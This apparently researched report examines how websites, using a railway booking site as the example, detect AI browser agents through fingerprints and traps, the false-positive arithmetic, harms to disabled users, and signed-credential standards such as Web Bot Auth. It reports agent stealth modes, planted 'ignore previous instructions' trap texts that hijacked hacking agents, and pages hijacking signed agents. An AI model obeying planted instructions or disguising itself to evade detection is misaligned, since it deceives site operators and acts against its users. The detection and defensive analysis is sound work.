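Most of these results describe agents with their default settings, which do little to disguise automation. Some agents also offer a "stealth" mode, but when Fayolle and colleagues switched it on, it often made the agent easier to detect. Browser Use passed reCAPTCHA v3 and Cloudflare's free settings in its ordinary mode but failed both in stealth mode. Crawl4AI's stealth mode got it past Cloudflare's free settings, which had stopped it before, but made it fail reCAPTCHA v3 and Turnstile, which it had passed in its ordinary mode.

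Crawl4AI's disguise changed only some of what the browser reported, so the traits contradicted each other. A contradiction can be stronger evidence than an unusual trait, because many people have an old browser or an odd screen, but few have a browser whose reported traits conflict. By contrast, the browser properties of Browser Use's stealth mode were so similar to those of its ordinary cloud version that the classifier confused the two.

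These failures show that two products hid their agents badly in early 2026, but not that hiding is hard for an operator who works at it. The tests used default settings and ready-made stealth modes, so a site owner can't use them to estimate how often such an operator would succeed.

### How long a fingerprint lasts

A fingerprint can change when someone updates the browser, the agent or the machine it runs on. Firefox 136 and Firefox 147 have different JA4 codes because the newer version lists one more extension. Even two builds of the same browser version, Chromium 145, had no JA4 codes in common when Fayolle and colleagues used one with Playwright and the other with Puppeteer, though the frameworks' own settings may have contributed. Skyvern, however, kept the same codes when it moved from Microsoft Edge 143 to Edge 144 during the study.

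Some changes in an agent's handshake come from the hardware it runs on. Kang and colleagues found that their agents fell into two groups according to which encryption method they listed first. Chromium chooses that order based on whether the computer's processor can speed up a particular method. An operator could therefore change its agent's handshake accidentally by renting different servers.

Some parts of ChatGPT Agent's fingerprint changed while others stayed the same. It produced seven different browser fingerprints during the *FP-Agent* study, and the operating system it reported switched between Linux and macOS. Its 1280 × 960 screen and 13 processor cores did not change, and Fayolle and colleagues had recorded both values earlier in the year. The agent pasted text into forms in *FP-Agent*, but OpenAI's agent typed one character at a time in later tests by Kang and colleagues. The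 two studies may have used different products as well as different versions, but a detector that relied on pasted text would have missed the later agent.

Fayolle and colleagues saw several tools change noticeably within four months. Nobody in these studies trained a classifier on one version of an agent and tested it on the next, so we don't know how fast accuracy declines. Kang and colleagues expect to need regular updates. *Known By Their Actions* reports that retraining is quick and takes few resources once someone has labelled recordings of the new model and the software that runs it. The railway could make such recordings by sending known agents to its own booking page after each release, but it couldn't do this for an agent it can't obtain or has never heard of.

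## How often would detection accuse real people or miss an agent?

Even if the railway keeps its fingerprints up to date, its detector will sometimes flag a person. The chance that a flagged visitor is an agent depends on how common agents are as well as on how good the detector is. So a detector can do very well in a study and still be wrong about most of the visitors it flags on a live site where agents are rare.

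### Why most flags can be wrong

When agents make up a smaller share of visits, more of a detector's flags are wrong, even if its error rates stay the same, because it has fewer agents to catch and more people to flag by mistake. In an invented example, a railway's website gets a million visits from people and agents, and its detector catches 99% of agents and wrongly flags 0.7% of people. If agents make 1% of the visits, the detector flags 9,900 of the 10,000 agents and 6,930 of the 990,000 people, so about 59% of its flags are right. If agents make only 0.1% of the visits, it flags 990 agents and 6,993 people, so only about 12% of its flags are right.

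The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = b × d ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

b is the base rate (the share of visits that agents make), d is the share of agents the detector catches, and f is the false positive rate. At a base rate of 0.2%, close to Packer's count for November 2026, about 22% of the same detector's flags would be correct. Catching every agent instead of 99% would raise that share by less than one percentage point. If agents grew to 10% of visits, 94% of the flags would be correct with no change to the detector.

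The formula also gives the false positive rate a site would need, or how rarely the detector would have to flag real people. The table shows this rate, assuming the detector still catches 99% of agents.

| Agents' share of visits | For half of flags to be right | For 90% to be right | For 99% to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 person in 100 | 1 in 900 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 0.2% | 1 in 500 | 1 in 4,500 | 1 in 50,000 |
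| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 9,100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| One in a million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 100 million |

The last row roughly matches Palisade's decoy servers, where only eight sessions, about one attempt in a million, looked like an AI agent. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.7% of the other attempts would have produced about 57,000 false alarms alongside those eight sessions. Palisade's trap produced far fewer false alarms because a script almost never answers a question in English by accident.

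Even so, one of the eight detections was the slow session that Reworr and Volkov thought was probably a person. If they were right, a single false positive in 8.1 million attempts meant that an eighth of the detections were wrong. They call for larger deployments to test the method for false positives.

### How many people a test needs

The fingerprinting studies included too few people to show false positive rates as low as those in the table. If a detector flags none of *n* people as agents, its true false positive rate is below roughly 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. Fayolle and colleagues had 40 human visits, only about eight of which would have been in each test. Even a perfect record on all 40 would be compatible with a false positive rate of up to 7.5%. For the 30 people in Kang and colleagues' study, the limit would be 10%.

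Wang and colleagues set aside a fifth of their sessions for testing, including about 109 human ones. Classifying all of those human sessions correctly would still be compatible with wrongly flagging up to 2.7% of human sessions as agents. The uncertainty is actually larger, because the human sessions came from 56 students who repeated each task, and a student's second flight booking probably looks a lot like the first.

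The true rates may be much lower than these limits. But the railway would need about 13,600 visits from different people, none of them flagged, to show that its detector flags fewer than one person in 4,500.

### Error rates of systems in use

Figures for commercial detectors are hard to get. Google's legal team refused when researchers at the University of California, Irvine, asked the company for large-scale reCAPTCHA data.

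Some outside measurements exist, mostly of misses. Venugopalan and Shafiq (2024), in *FP-Inconsistent*, ordered traffic from 20 services that promised undetectable bots. Of half a million requests, the commercial detector DataDome missed about 53% and another, BotD, missed about 45%. The researchers' own method, which looks for contradictions in a browser's fingerprint, wrongly flagged 3.16% of real users.

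Whether wrongly flagging 3.2% of people is acceptable depends on what the site is looking for. Ordinary bots made up 44% of the visitors Packer counted. If a detector caught only half of those bots and wrongly flagged 3.2% of people, about 93% of its flags would be right. If the site were looking only for AI agents, which make up 0.2% of visits, about 6% of the detector's flags would be right even if it caught every agent. A product with a good record against bots may therefore be nearly useless for picking out agents.

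The Irvine researchers Searles, Prapty and Tsudik (2025) instead collected their own data for *Understanding reCAPTCHAv2 via a Large-Scale Live User Study*, by adding Google's checkbox to a page where students created accounts and reset passwords. Over 13 months, more than 3,600 people used it without knowing about the study. They had to log in to the campus network first, so the researchers could be confident they were human.

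On the "easy" setting, Google's background check accepted the checkbox click in 80% of 9,538 sessions. It required an image puzzle in the other 20%, which is the false positive rate at this first stage. Only 19 sessions (0.2%) ended in failure. Sessions with an image puzzle took 10.3 seconds on average, against 1.85 seconds for the checkbox alone, so being wrongly suspected added about 8.5 seconds on average.

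A site can therefore tolerate a high false positive rate if flagged visitors only face a second test that people pass and machines fail. This is the best argument for using imperfect detectors. The approach worked well for reCAPTCHA while its puzzles were hard for machines, but agents now pass many of them, so the second test clears agents as well as people.

The students were also mostly young and used to computers, which made CAPTCHAs easier for them. *Observing CAPTCHAS "in the Wild"* (Searles and Tsudik, 2023) reports that 1,400 paid online workers got 81% of reCAPTCHA's image puzzles right, compared with 93% for the students. On hCAPTCHA, a rival product, the workers got between 71% and 81% right and typically took 18 to 32 seconds. Older people were slower on almost every type of CAPTCHA.

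In a follow-up, 174 of 574 people (30%) gave up before the end. Between a quarter and a half of those 174 left before solving the first CAPTCHA, so a website can't assume it would lose 30% of its customers, but it would probably lose some.

In *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026), thirty sighted people passed reCAPTCHA in 90 of 109 attempts (83%) and took 13.3 seconds on average. Visually impaired participants took between 14.5 and 20 seconds. The researchers were promoting a competing design, so they had a reason to show reCAPTCHA at its worst, but the pass rate is close to the 81% from 2023.

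Cloudflare serves 7.6 billion challenges a day, so even an error rate of one in a thousand would mean 7.6 million mistakes daily.

### The people a detector gets wrong

An average false positive rate doesn't show how false alarms are distributed among people. A rate of 0.7% could mean that every passenger has a 0.7% chance of a false alarm on each visit to buy a ticket. It could also mean that 99 passengers out of 100 have a 0.2% chance and the hundredth has a 50% chance. The evidence suggests that real errors are closer to the second pattern, because the same unusual equipment or habits set off the detector each time.

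Disabled people are the clearest example of real users whom detection could mistake for agents. W3C's *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021), a draft from the organisation that sets web standards, describes how each kind of puzzle shuts out a different group. A blind person can't pick the hammer out of a set of pictures, a dyslexic person may not be able to read distorted letters, and someone with dyscalculia may fail simple arithmetic. Sound versions help some blind users but not people who are both deaf and blind.

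Background checks were meant to spare people these puzzles, but W3C reports that reCAPTCHA v2 often still showed the visual puzzle to people who used a keyboard instead of a mouse, as many screen reader users do. Some who then asked for the audio version were told that their "computer or network may be sending automated queries", a false alarm that blocked them from the only test they could pass. W3C's account is five years old, and its own tests of Google's demonstration page mostly went well, so the problem may be rarer now.

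Classifiers trained on behaviour could also mistake real people for agents. A passenger who moves through the booking form with the Tab key leaves no pointer path between clicks, like the agents in Wang and colleagues' study. Dictation software and password managers can enter a whole line of text at once, much as several agents do. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their undergraduates don't represent the full range of human behaviour. If the railway trained its detector on similar data, it wouldn't find out how the detector classifies these passengers until they complained.

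Traps can also catch blind people who use screen readers. A common honeypot is a form field that the page hides from view, so that only software fills it in. If the page hides the field carelessly, a screen reader will read it aloud. On the sign-in page of its loyalty programme, the hotel company Hilton labelled the field "This field is for robots only. Please leave blank." The label protects blind customers and still catches simple scripts, which fill in every field they find. But an AI agent can also read the label and leave the field blank.

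Other people look suspicious because they protect their privacy. W3C found that private browsing, or clearing or blocking cookies, could be enough to trigger a puzzle. Some privacy browsers also misreport a computer's traits to prevent tracking, which may produce the kind of contradiction that Venugopalan and Shafiq's method checks for. People with old, slow devices face longer waits when a check makes the browser complete a calculation.

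When a site blocks an IP address because one user runs an aggressive bot, it also blocks everyone else who shares that address. Giotsas and Fayed explain in *One IP address, many users* (2025) that one address may now represent hundreds or even thousands of users, because mobile networks and internet providers ran short of addresses and began sharing them. The harm falls mostly on countries that received few addresses in the internet's early years. People there are more likely to have their connections slowed or blocked, according to Slashdot's *ISPs More Likely To Throttle Netizens Who Connect Through Carrier-Grade NAT*.

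### When a person and an agent share a visit

These calculations assume that each visit has a correct label. But if a passenger has Claude for Chrome find a train, then changes the seat and enters the card number themselves, flagging the visit as an agent's correctly labels the search but mislabels the payment.

Fayolle and colleagues and Wang and colleagues recorded only sessions that belonged entirely to a person or entirely to a tool, so their studies don't show how a detector would handle a visit shared between a person and an agent. Many of Wang and colleagues' measures are also summaries, such as the average time between keystrokes. If an agent typed half the text and a person the other half, the average could match neither. A detector that judged each action separately would do better in principle, but it would have less evidence for each judgement. Typing a card number, for example,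 takes less than the minute or so of activity that Wang and colleagues' combined classifier needed.

A login doesn't prove that a visitor is a person either. The Irvine researchers could treat everyone with a student login as a person, but they published before Claude for Chrome came out. An agent in a student's browser could now use the same login, so anyone repeating the study would need another way to tell which visitors were people.

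The right label also depends on why the site wants one. An advertiser on the timetable page should count the visit as an agent's, since no person looked at the page. But a fraud team checking the card should count it as a passenger's, since the cardholder typed in the number and meant to buy the ticket. No single label for the whole visit is right for both purposes, so a site that insists on one will make mistakes that a more accurate detector can't prevent.

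The hardest case is an agent that acts for a disabled person. A blind passenger who can't use a railway's seat map may ask an agent to choose a seat. The detector would correctly flag the visit as an agent's, and the flag would count as a success in any of these studies. But if the railway then blocked the visit, it would turn away a disabled customer who might have no other way to buy the ticket online.

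No sharp line separates this agent from the assistive software people already use. A screen reader also stands between the person and the page and passes on commands. The main difference is that an agent chooses some of the steps itself, which may be why the passenger wants it.

The railway could try to exempt disabled passengers, but it would have to know who they are. W3C says disabled people and the organisations that serve them usually oppose registration schemes for this purpose because of the loss of privacy and the stigma. If the railway instead exempted any visitor that appeared to use a screen reader, an undeclared agent could easily claim the exemption.

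### Misses that nobody counts

Some people wrongly flagged as agents will complain, though many will simply leave. An agent that gets past the detector has no reason to complain, and the log records it as a person. The railway therefore can't calculate a miss rate, because it doesn't know how many agents it missed or how many came in total.

Researchers get round this by arranging the visits themselves. Venugopalan and Shafiq knew that DataDome missed 53% of requests because they had ordered the traffic, so all of it came from bots. The result applies to those 20 services and would extend to other bots only if they resembled the ones for sale. An operator with a better method might well keep it private.

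A trap that catches one agent can miss another, even when both run on the same model. Before Reworr and Volkov put their decoys online, they tried several planted texts on two hacking agents that both used GPT-4o but organised its reasoning differently. One text, an order to ignore previous instructions, worked 82% of the time on one agent and 6% on the other. If they had tested only the first agent, they might have concluded that this text caught most agents. They chose a different text, which worked every time on both, but they couldn't test it on other people's agents.

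Fayolle and colleagues also left their test sites open to uninvited visitors for about three months in early 2026, outside the weeks of their own experiments. Their classifier found no clear match in this traffic with any agent they had studied. They consider this unsurprising, because most of the visitors were crawlers and scanners and few ran the page's scripts. They are probably right, since an obscure site about clocks gives an agent little reason to visit. But the classifier would also have found no clear match if a few agents of an unfamiliar kind had visited.

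Traps that rely on marked content can also fail to detect a scraper. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) describes using such traps to learn which scraper supplies which chatbot. A chatbot may have received the page and still leave the marked detail out of its answer. The researchers ask a follow-up question to reduce these misses, but a chatbot that omits the detail both times looks the same as one that never received the page.

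The railway could compare two detectors that work in different ways, such as a trap and a fingerprint, and count the agents that one catches and the other misses. It could also use the overlap to estimate how many agents escaped both, but only if the two detectors failed independently. An operator deliberately hiding an agent would probably try to evade both, so the estimate would be too low for the agents the railway most wants to find.

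## How do signed agent credentials work?

Detecting agents would matter less if they identified themselves in a way that impostors couldn't copy. Web Bot Auth, a draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), is meant to make that possible. It lets an automated visitor sign its requests so that a website can check where they came from.

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft by Meunier and Major (2026) of Cloudflare and Google, starts from the faults of older ways for agents to identify themselves. The user-agent string is easy to falsify, and the draft points out that it also causes trouble for honest agents. An agent that runs on Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, may need to send Chromium's usual string so that pages display properly, even though its operator also wants it to give its own name.

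A published list of network addresses is harder to fake, but it works badly when operators share infrastructure. Many operators rent servers from a cloud company, which lists the addresses as its own. The operator then publishes the same addresses, and little connects this second list to whoever is renting the servers. If the operator gives up a server, its address can pass to someone else, and an outdated list will then wrongly identify the new user as the old operator. Buying dedicated addresses is expensive, and they may have a bad reputation from earlier use.

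An operator could also agree on a password with each website. That is manageable for a few partners but not for the whole web, and a thief could steal the password from any website that stores it.

### One signed request

Public-key signatures don't require a shared password. The operator generates two mathematically linked keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other. The operator then uses the private key to compute a signature from a message. Anyone with the public key can verify the signature, but can't feasibly use that key to produce one. If someone changes even one character of the signed message, verification fails.

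Before an agent visits any website, its operator puts the operator's public keys in a file called a key directory, at a fixed location on the operator's own domain. When the agent asks the railway for Friday's timetable, it signs the railway's domain name, the address of the key directory and a few settings, including a validity period. It sends the request with three extra headers. `Signature` contains the signature, `Signature-Input` lists what the signature covers, and `Signature-Agent` gives the address of the key directory.

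The railway's server fetches the directory, unless it already has a recent copy, and picks the key identified in the request. It then reassembles the signed text from the request and uses the key to check the signature against that text. If the signature is valid, the railway follows its own policy, which might be to let the agent in, limit how many pages it can open per minute, or turn it away. A company that filters traffic for the railway, such as Cloudflare, can check the signature instead.

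The table shows the parts of an example request from the draft. The key code and signature are short placeholders for much longer strings.

| Element | Value in the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `Host` | `origin.example.com` | The website the agent is visiting |
| `Signature-Agent` | `signer.example.com` | Where the website can find the operator's keys |
| `@authority` | Same as `Host` | Ties the signature to this website |
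| `created` | `1700000000` | When the agent signed, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
| `expires` | `1700011111` | When the signature runs out, about three hours later |
| `keyid` | `ba3e64==` | Which of the operator's keys to use |
| `tag` | `web-bot-auth` | Marks the signature as a Web Bot Auth signature |
| `Signature` | `abc==` | The signature itself |

Every signed request must include `created`, `expires`, `keyid` and the tag `web-bot-auth`. The signature must also cover the `Signature-Agent` entry and either `@authority` (the website's domain name) or `@target-uri` (the full address of the requested page). The `keyid` is a code computed from the key, so the website can confirm that it has the right key.

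If an agent sends an unsigned request, the railway can refuse it and ask for a signed version, specifying what the signature should cover.

### Copied signatures

The signature covers the destination so that one website can't reuse it on another. If the railway sent a signature it had received to a bank, verification would fail because the signature covers the railway's name, not the bank's.

The protection is weaker within the railway's own site. A signature that covers only `@authority` is valid for any request to that domain until it expires, so someone who copied a signed request for the timetable could attach its signature to a booking. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, and they encourage agents to sign the page's address and the type of request as well. Even then, the signature doesn't cover what the agent typed into a form. To protect the date and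 the number of tickets, the agent would have to compute a short code from the form's contents and sign that too. The draft leaves this optional because most automated visitors only read pages.

A nonce, a value meant to be used only once, can stop an exact copy of a signed request from being accepted. The website records each nonce and rejects any it has already seen. Nonces are optional, and the Web Bot Auth draft adds no rules about them beyond those in HTTP Message Signatures, the general standard for signing web requests that it builds on. They may be awkward for a large website, because all the servers that check signatures have to share one up-to-date record.

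Outsiders can't easily copy a signature in transit, because the connection is encrypted. A signature is more likely to leak from a system that handles the request legitimately, such as an intermediary server or a log that stores full headers. Patton (2025) told the IETF's HTTP group in October that he and another engineer, Jonathan Hoyland, were concerned that these signatures might not be secure enough for identifying bots. They proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, so that a copy would fail on any other connection.

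The September 2026 draft doesn't tie a signature to the encrypted connection, so the signature can pass through intermediaries that open a new connection to the website. This seems reasonable when an agent is only reading a railway timetable. For a booking, the railway should require a signature that expires quickly and covers the contents of the form.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with a private key signed those parts of the request, and that the matching public key is published at a particular web address. The website needs other information to link that address to a company. If the railway knows which domain belongs to Google and finds the key in that domain's directory, it can reasonably treat the request as Google's. When the domain is unfamiliar, the railway can only tell that requests signed with the same key come from the same party.

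The key directory has a reserved location, so whoever runs the domain vouches for the keys there. An operator may also publish keys at an ordinary page address, but on a hosting service where customers put up their own pages, that address might show only that one of the customers published the keys.

Websites also have to check the address and the key together. In November 2025, Hoyland warned the working group that anyone can host anyone else's public key, according to minutes published by the IETF (2025). Copying a public key doesn't let the copier sign with it. But if the railway stored every key it had ever seen in one pool, a stranger could sign a request with their own key, give a famous operator's address, and pass the check, and that operator would have no way to notice. The current draft therefore requires websites to look up each key under the address where they found it. It also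 recommends that a directory be signed with each key it lists, which someone who had only copied the keys couldn't do.

A signature doesn't show that the operator is honest or that the agent will behave well. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) argues that the web's new identity layer for agents will tell a site who is visiting but not whether to let them in. An agent can also sign a statement of its purpose, but the railway would then know only who made the statement. If a malicious page hijacks a signed agent with planted instructions, the agent can turn hostile without its operator's knowledge, and its requests will still carry valid signatures.

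The signature also doesn't establish who the user is or whether they consented. The working group's charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, puts authentication of the end user out of scope. A scalper and an ordinary passenger using the same commercial agent would therefore arrive with equally valid signatures from the same operator.

The signature also doesn't identify the language model. None of the required elements specifies one, and an operator could switch models without changing its keys. Nor does the signature establish that the visitor is an AI agent, because the charter also covers search crawlers, web archivers and programs that check for broken links. To tell whether it is one, the railway would have to know what the operator uses each key for. Meunier and Major advise operators to give different agents different keys and directories, which would help.

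A website may fail to confirm a signature because the signature is invalid, either forged or broken by an intermediary that changed a signed header on the way. The website may also be unable to tell whether the signature is valid, for example because the operator's directory is offline. Meunier and Major recommend keeping these cases separate and treating requests in the second case as neither trusted nor fake.

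A missing signature means even less, because neither people's browsers nor most bots sign their requests. An operator may also sign only part of its traffic. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta began signing some of Muse's requests around 12 October 2026, but that few carried a signature by the end of that month. An unsigned request in Muse's name could therefore be genuine.

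### When someone steals a key

Anyone who steals an operator's private key can impersonate that operator on every website that accepts its signatures. The draft has no way to cancel a key immediately. The operator removes the stolen key from its directory and publishes a new one, but each website keeps accepting the old key until it refreshes its copy of the directory. In the draft's example, a website may keep its copy for a day, so the stolen key could work for up to a day after its removal.

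A shorter refresh period would limit the damage, but websites would have to fetch directories more often. If a directory is unreachable, websites must keep the keys they already hold. Otherwise, a technical fault at one operator would make all its agents unrecognisable.

An operator can replace its key without losing its reputation, because websites recognise the operator by its address rather than its key.

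Signing is also easier for cloud agents than for local ones, because the private key must stay secret. A cloud agent's operator can keep the key on its own servers. If it put one shared key in a program that runs on users' computers, any user might be able to extract it. Giving each user a separate key would limit the damage from a theft, but Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one person could be used for tracking. A local agent could have its operator's server sign each request, but the server would then learn which websites the user visits.

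### Operators nobody has heard of

Operators don't need anyone's approval to start signing requests. A student who builds an agent can publish a key the same day, and any website can use that key to verify the agent's requests without having dealt with the student before. The system is deliberately open, so a valid signature doesn't indicate the agent's quality.

Signatures are much better for welcoming agents than for banning them, because if the railway blocks an address, the operator can abandon it and publish new keys elsewhere. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for honest operators that want websites to recognise them. Operators have a reason to keep an address with a good record and drop one with a bad record, so the railway should trust an unknown address no more than an unsigned visitor.

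*Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), a companion draft, defines a file in which an agent gives its identity, its purpose, its keys and the number of requests websites should expect. This file would help new operators introduce themselves. The railway could compare the stated number of requests with its own log, which is useful when it doesn't know the operator. The stated purpose would be much harder to check.

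Someone also has to keep track of who behaves well, and the group's charter excludes that work. Large companies that filter traffic for many websites are in the best position to do it, since a new agent may visit a single railway's site only a few times. At the November 2025 meeting, John Levine compared the problem to spam and noted that email reputation systems are still imperfect after three decades of development.

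### The dispute over naming bots

The group's sharpest disagreement was also about reputation. The IETF approved the charter on 23 October 2025. Less than two weeks later, the group's meeting went so badly that the chairs skipped the detailed proposals to return to the question of what problem the group was trying to solve. David Schinazi, one of the chairs, acknowledged that many people in the room disagreed with the charter.

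Mark Nottingham, who presented the original motivation for the work, said that identity has useful properties but warned that reputation builds up over time and could concentrate the field in a few bots. Daniel Gillmor feared that signatures would provide "a fast lane for well-resourced providers" while the contest between websites and hidden bots continued. Alissa Cooper doubted that identity was a good proxy for behaviour, which is what websites care about, and said the group should focus on well-meaning independent operators with few resources.

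Gillmor's example was a bot run by Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, to see what prices a website shows an anonymous person. If the bot has to identify itself, the website could block it or show it different prices. The railway could do the same to a bot checking whether its fares rise after repeated searches.

This objection is strong, but it mostly concerns what happens if websites start to demand signatures. The draft makes signing voluntary and gives websites no grounds to treat unsigned requests differently, so the price-checking bot could choose not to sign. The danger is that websites will come to refuse unsigned visitors anyway, which a technical standard can't prevent.

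Eric Rescorla, who argued at the meeting that anonymous browsing is worth protecting, later co-wrote an alternative. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes letting a website learn that someone has vouched for a bot without learning which bot it is. A bot first registers with an organisation called an anchor, which might check that the bot's operator is a real company or charge $100. The anchor then gives the bot a signed endorsement.

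When the bot reaches the railway's site, it proves that it has a valid endorsement from that anchor and hasn't already used it there during the current period. It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing else. The railway, or a service acting for it, then issues the bot a credential good for a limited number of requests. Neither the railway nor the anchor can tell which registered bot is visiting.

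| | Web Bot Auth | Anonymous Bot Authentication |
|---|---|---|
| What the website learns | The address where the signer publishes its keys | Which anchor vouched for the bot |
| Limiting one bot's requests | Yes | Yes |
| Blocking or favouring one particular bot | Yes | No |
| Linking a bot's visits to each other | Yes | No |
| Who judges the bot's conduct | The website | The anchor |

The anonymous scheme would keep the railway from singling out the Consumer Reports bot, though the railway could still show endorsed bots as a group different prices from other visitors. But if one bot tried stolen passwords on the login page, the railway couldn't ban it by name and would have a harder time spotting the pattern. Where registration is cheap, one operator could also collect many endorsements and exceed its limit. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge these weaknesses and note that their design has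 not yet had much security analysis.

In July 2026 the group scheduled 40 minutes for each proposal, according to an agenda from the IETF (2026). The history page for the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) shows that the group adopted the signature proposal on 1 September as draft-ietf-webbotauth-httpsig-protocol-00. Adoption means the group will work from this text, which can still change a great deal. The group had planned to send finished specifications for approval by April 2026, so it is at least several months late. Operators and websites are already using earlier versions, and the draft describes how to recognise an older form of the `Signature-Agent` header that some agents still send.

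### Adding the user's permission

A well-known agent service may send requests for many people under one signature. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes how agents act for millions of users while websites see only an intermediary. If one of those users is a scalper, the railway might have to either block the whole service or tolerate the scalper.

A Hashed User ID would also let a website act on a single account behind a shared agent, according to Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*. A hash is a code computed from other data. The same account can produce the same code on each visit without revealing the user's name. But if the code were the same on every website, companies could compare their records and follow one person around the web. Rijo adds that a new coalition, whose members have not been named,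 is taking the question of agent identity to the IETF.

Telling accounts apart still doesn't show what any user agreed to. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, recommends three checks before an agent does anything important. The service first verifies the operator's signature. It then checks that the user's permission covers this exact action and hasn't expired or been cancelled. Finally, it applies its own limits, such as capping spending or asking the user again before anything irreversible.

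The permission for the train to Paris might allow one ticket for Friday morning, at no more than €80, bought before Thursday night. If the hijacked agent tried to buy six tickets, its signature would pass the first check, but the purchase would fail the second. The user would also get a receipt and a way to challenge what the agent did.

The railway needs some reason to believe that the user really gave the agent permission. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose extending the login systems that many websites already use. They start from OAuth, the standard that lets a person give one service limited access to an account on another without sharing a password. The agent would carry linked credentials that identify the user, identify the agent and state what the user has allowed it to do. A website could check all three, and the user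 could withdraw the permission later.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, applies signed requests to shopping. An agent that Visa has approved signs its requests to a shop and marks whether it is browsing or paying. It can also pass on signed details that help the shop recognise a returning customer and take payment. This is a practical answer to the problem of unknown operators because the shop can rely on the judgement of a company it already deals with. But Visa decides which agents qualify, and people at the IETF meeting worried about this kind of concentration of control.

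Even perfect proof that a user authorised an agent wouldn't distinguish a passenger from a scalper, because a scalper can also validly authorise an agent to buy a ticket. The railway would still need ordinary rules, such as a limit on tickets per customer, but it could apply them to individual customers instead of a whole agent service.

Web Bot Auth supplies only part of this chain, by allowing several signatures on one request. In one of the draft's examples, a user's agent signs a request and passes it to a browser running on another company's servers, and the browser adds its own signature over the first. The website can verify that both handled the request, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it. Meunier and Major leave delegation to a separate specification. The July 2026 programme of the IETF's OAuth group included a talk on the same problem, covering the uses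 of agent authorisation and the gaps in existing standards.

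## Which agents declare themselves, and what do they gain or lose?

Any operator can sign its agents' requests, but of the 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent did so. The index records what developers had published by 31 December 2025. Seven of the 30 agents had a stable user-agent string and a published list of network addresses, which let websites check who was visiting. Six used a user-agent string like Chrome's and connected from household addresses or the user's own machine, so their visits looked like ordinary human traffic.

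The index counts what developers disclose, which isn't always what their agents do. The researchers read documentation and tried some products but didn't test how the agents behaved on websites. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Thirteen of the 30 are platforms that businesses use to automate office work, which probably visit a railway's booking page less often than the browser agents do.

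Even an agent that signs its requests can be easy to overlook. In August 2025 the software developer Willison examined the headers that ChatGPT's agent sent. The user-agent string named Chrome, and only a separate header identified chatgpt.com as the signer, so a site that sorted its log by user-agent string would have recorded the visit as Chrome. The signature was stricter than the current draft of Web Bot Auth requires. It covered the page's path and the type of request as well as the domain, included a one-time value and expired after an hour.

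### Who declares in late 2026

OpenAI still signs requests from the browser that ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers, and explains in *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* how site owners can verify them. Other operators, including Google and Meta, have moved towards declaring their agents since the index closed. Google uses the name Google-Agent, and Meta began signing some of Muse's requests in October 2026.

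Smaller operators also sign their requests. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* lists the first four agents it classed as "signed agents": ChatGPT agent, Goose from the payments company Block, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. This was a change for Browserbase. An earlier comparison, Castle's *From detection to trust*, found that neither Browserbase nor Skyvern identified itself, although Castle could recognise both by their fingerprints.

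Perplexity's Comet is the best-known agent that doesn't declare itself. The AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry found no published way to identify it. Its requests come from the user's home IP address and, according to outside reports, it sends the same user-agent string as Chrome.

| Agent | Operator or developer | How it appears to a website |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's cloud browser | OpenAI | Signed |
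| Browserbase, Anchor Browser, Goose | Browserbase, Anchor Browser, Block | Signed |
| Google-Agent | Google | Gives its own name in the user-agent string |
| Manus | Meta | On Cloudflare's list of verified bots |
| Muse | Meta | Signed on a few requests, unsigned on most |
| Comet | Perplexity | Reportedly like Chrome, from the user's address |
| Claude for Chrome | Anthropic | Like the user's own Chrome, unsigned |
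| Browser Use | Open source | Unsigned, and marketed as browsing "like a human" |
| Skyvern | Skyvern | Unsigned |

The entries for Claude for Chrome, Browser Use and Skyvern are based mainly on Fayolle and colleagues' early 2026 tests of six agents, in which only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. The operators of these three agents may have changed their practice since then.

Most of the agents that declare themselves run on their operator's servers, where a private key is easy to protect. Comet and Claude for Chrome run in the user's browser. Declarations are therefore most common among cloud agents, which a website could often have recognised anyway, and rarest among browser agents, which are the hardest to tell from their users.

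Signed requests are probably still a minority of agent traffic. HUMAN attributed 59% of the agent requests it saw in October 2026 to Muse, and few of Muse's requests were signed. Even if every other agent had signed all its requests, the signed share would have been little more than 41%. The actual share must have been lower, because Comet and others don't sign. These figures cover only the websites of HUMAN's customers.

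### What a declaration buys

An operator that declares its agent gains access to websites that admit only agents they recognise, but loses access to websites that refuse the agent and couldn't detect it if it were undeclared. The operator benefits overall if its users visit the first kind of website more than the second.

OpenAI is counting on the first kind. It encourages partner sites to let its verified traffic through their sign-in and checkout pages. Sites hosted by Vercel, a cloud platform, don't need to do anything, because Vercel checks the signatures automatically. If the railway used Vercel, ChatGPT could arrive at the payment page as a verified visitor.

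The IETF draft *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (June 2026) gives four reasons for agents to identify themselves: complying with transparency rules, letting websites manage their resources and control access, preventing impersonation, and allowing different levels of service for people and automated visitors. Preventing impersonation helps an honest operator. Different levels of service could help or hurt that operator, since the railway could give declared agents a faster connection to its timetable or put them at the back of the queue for tickets.

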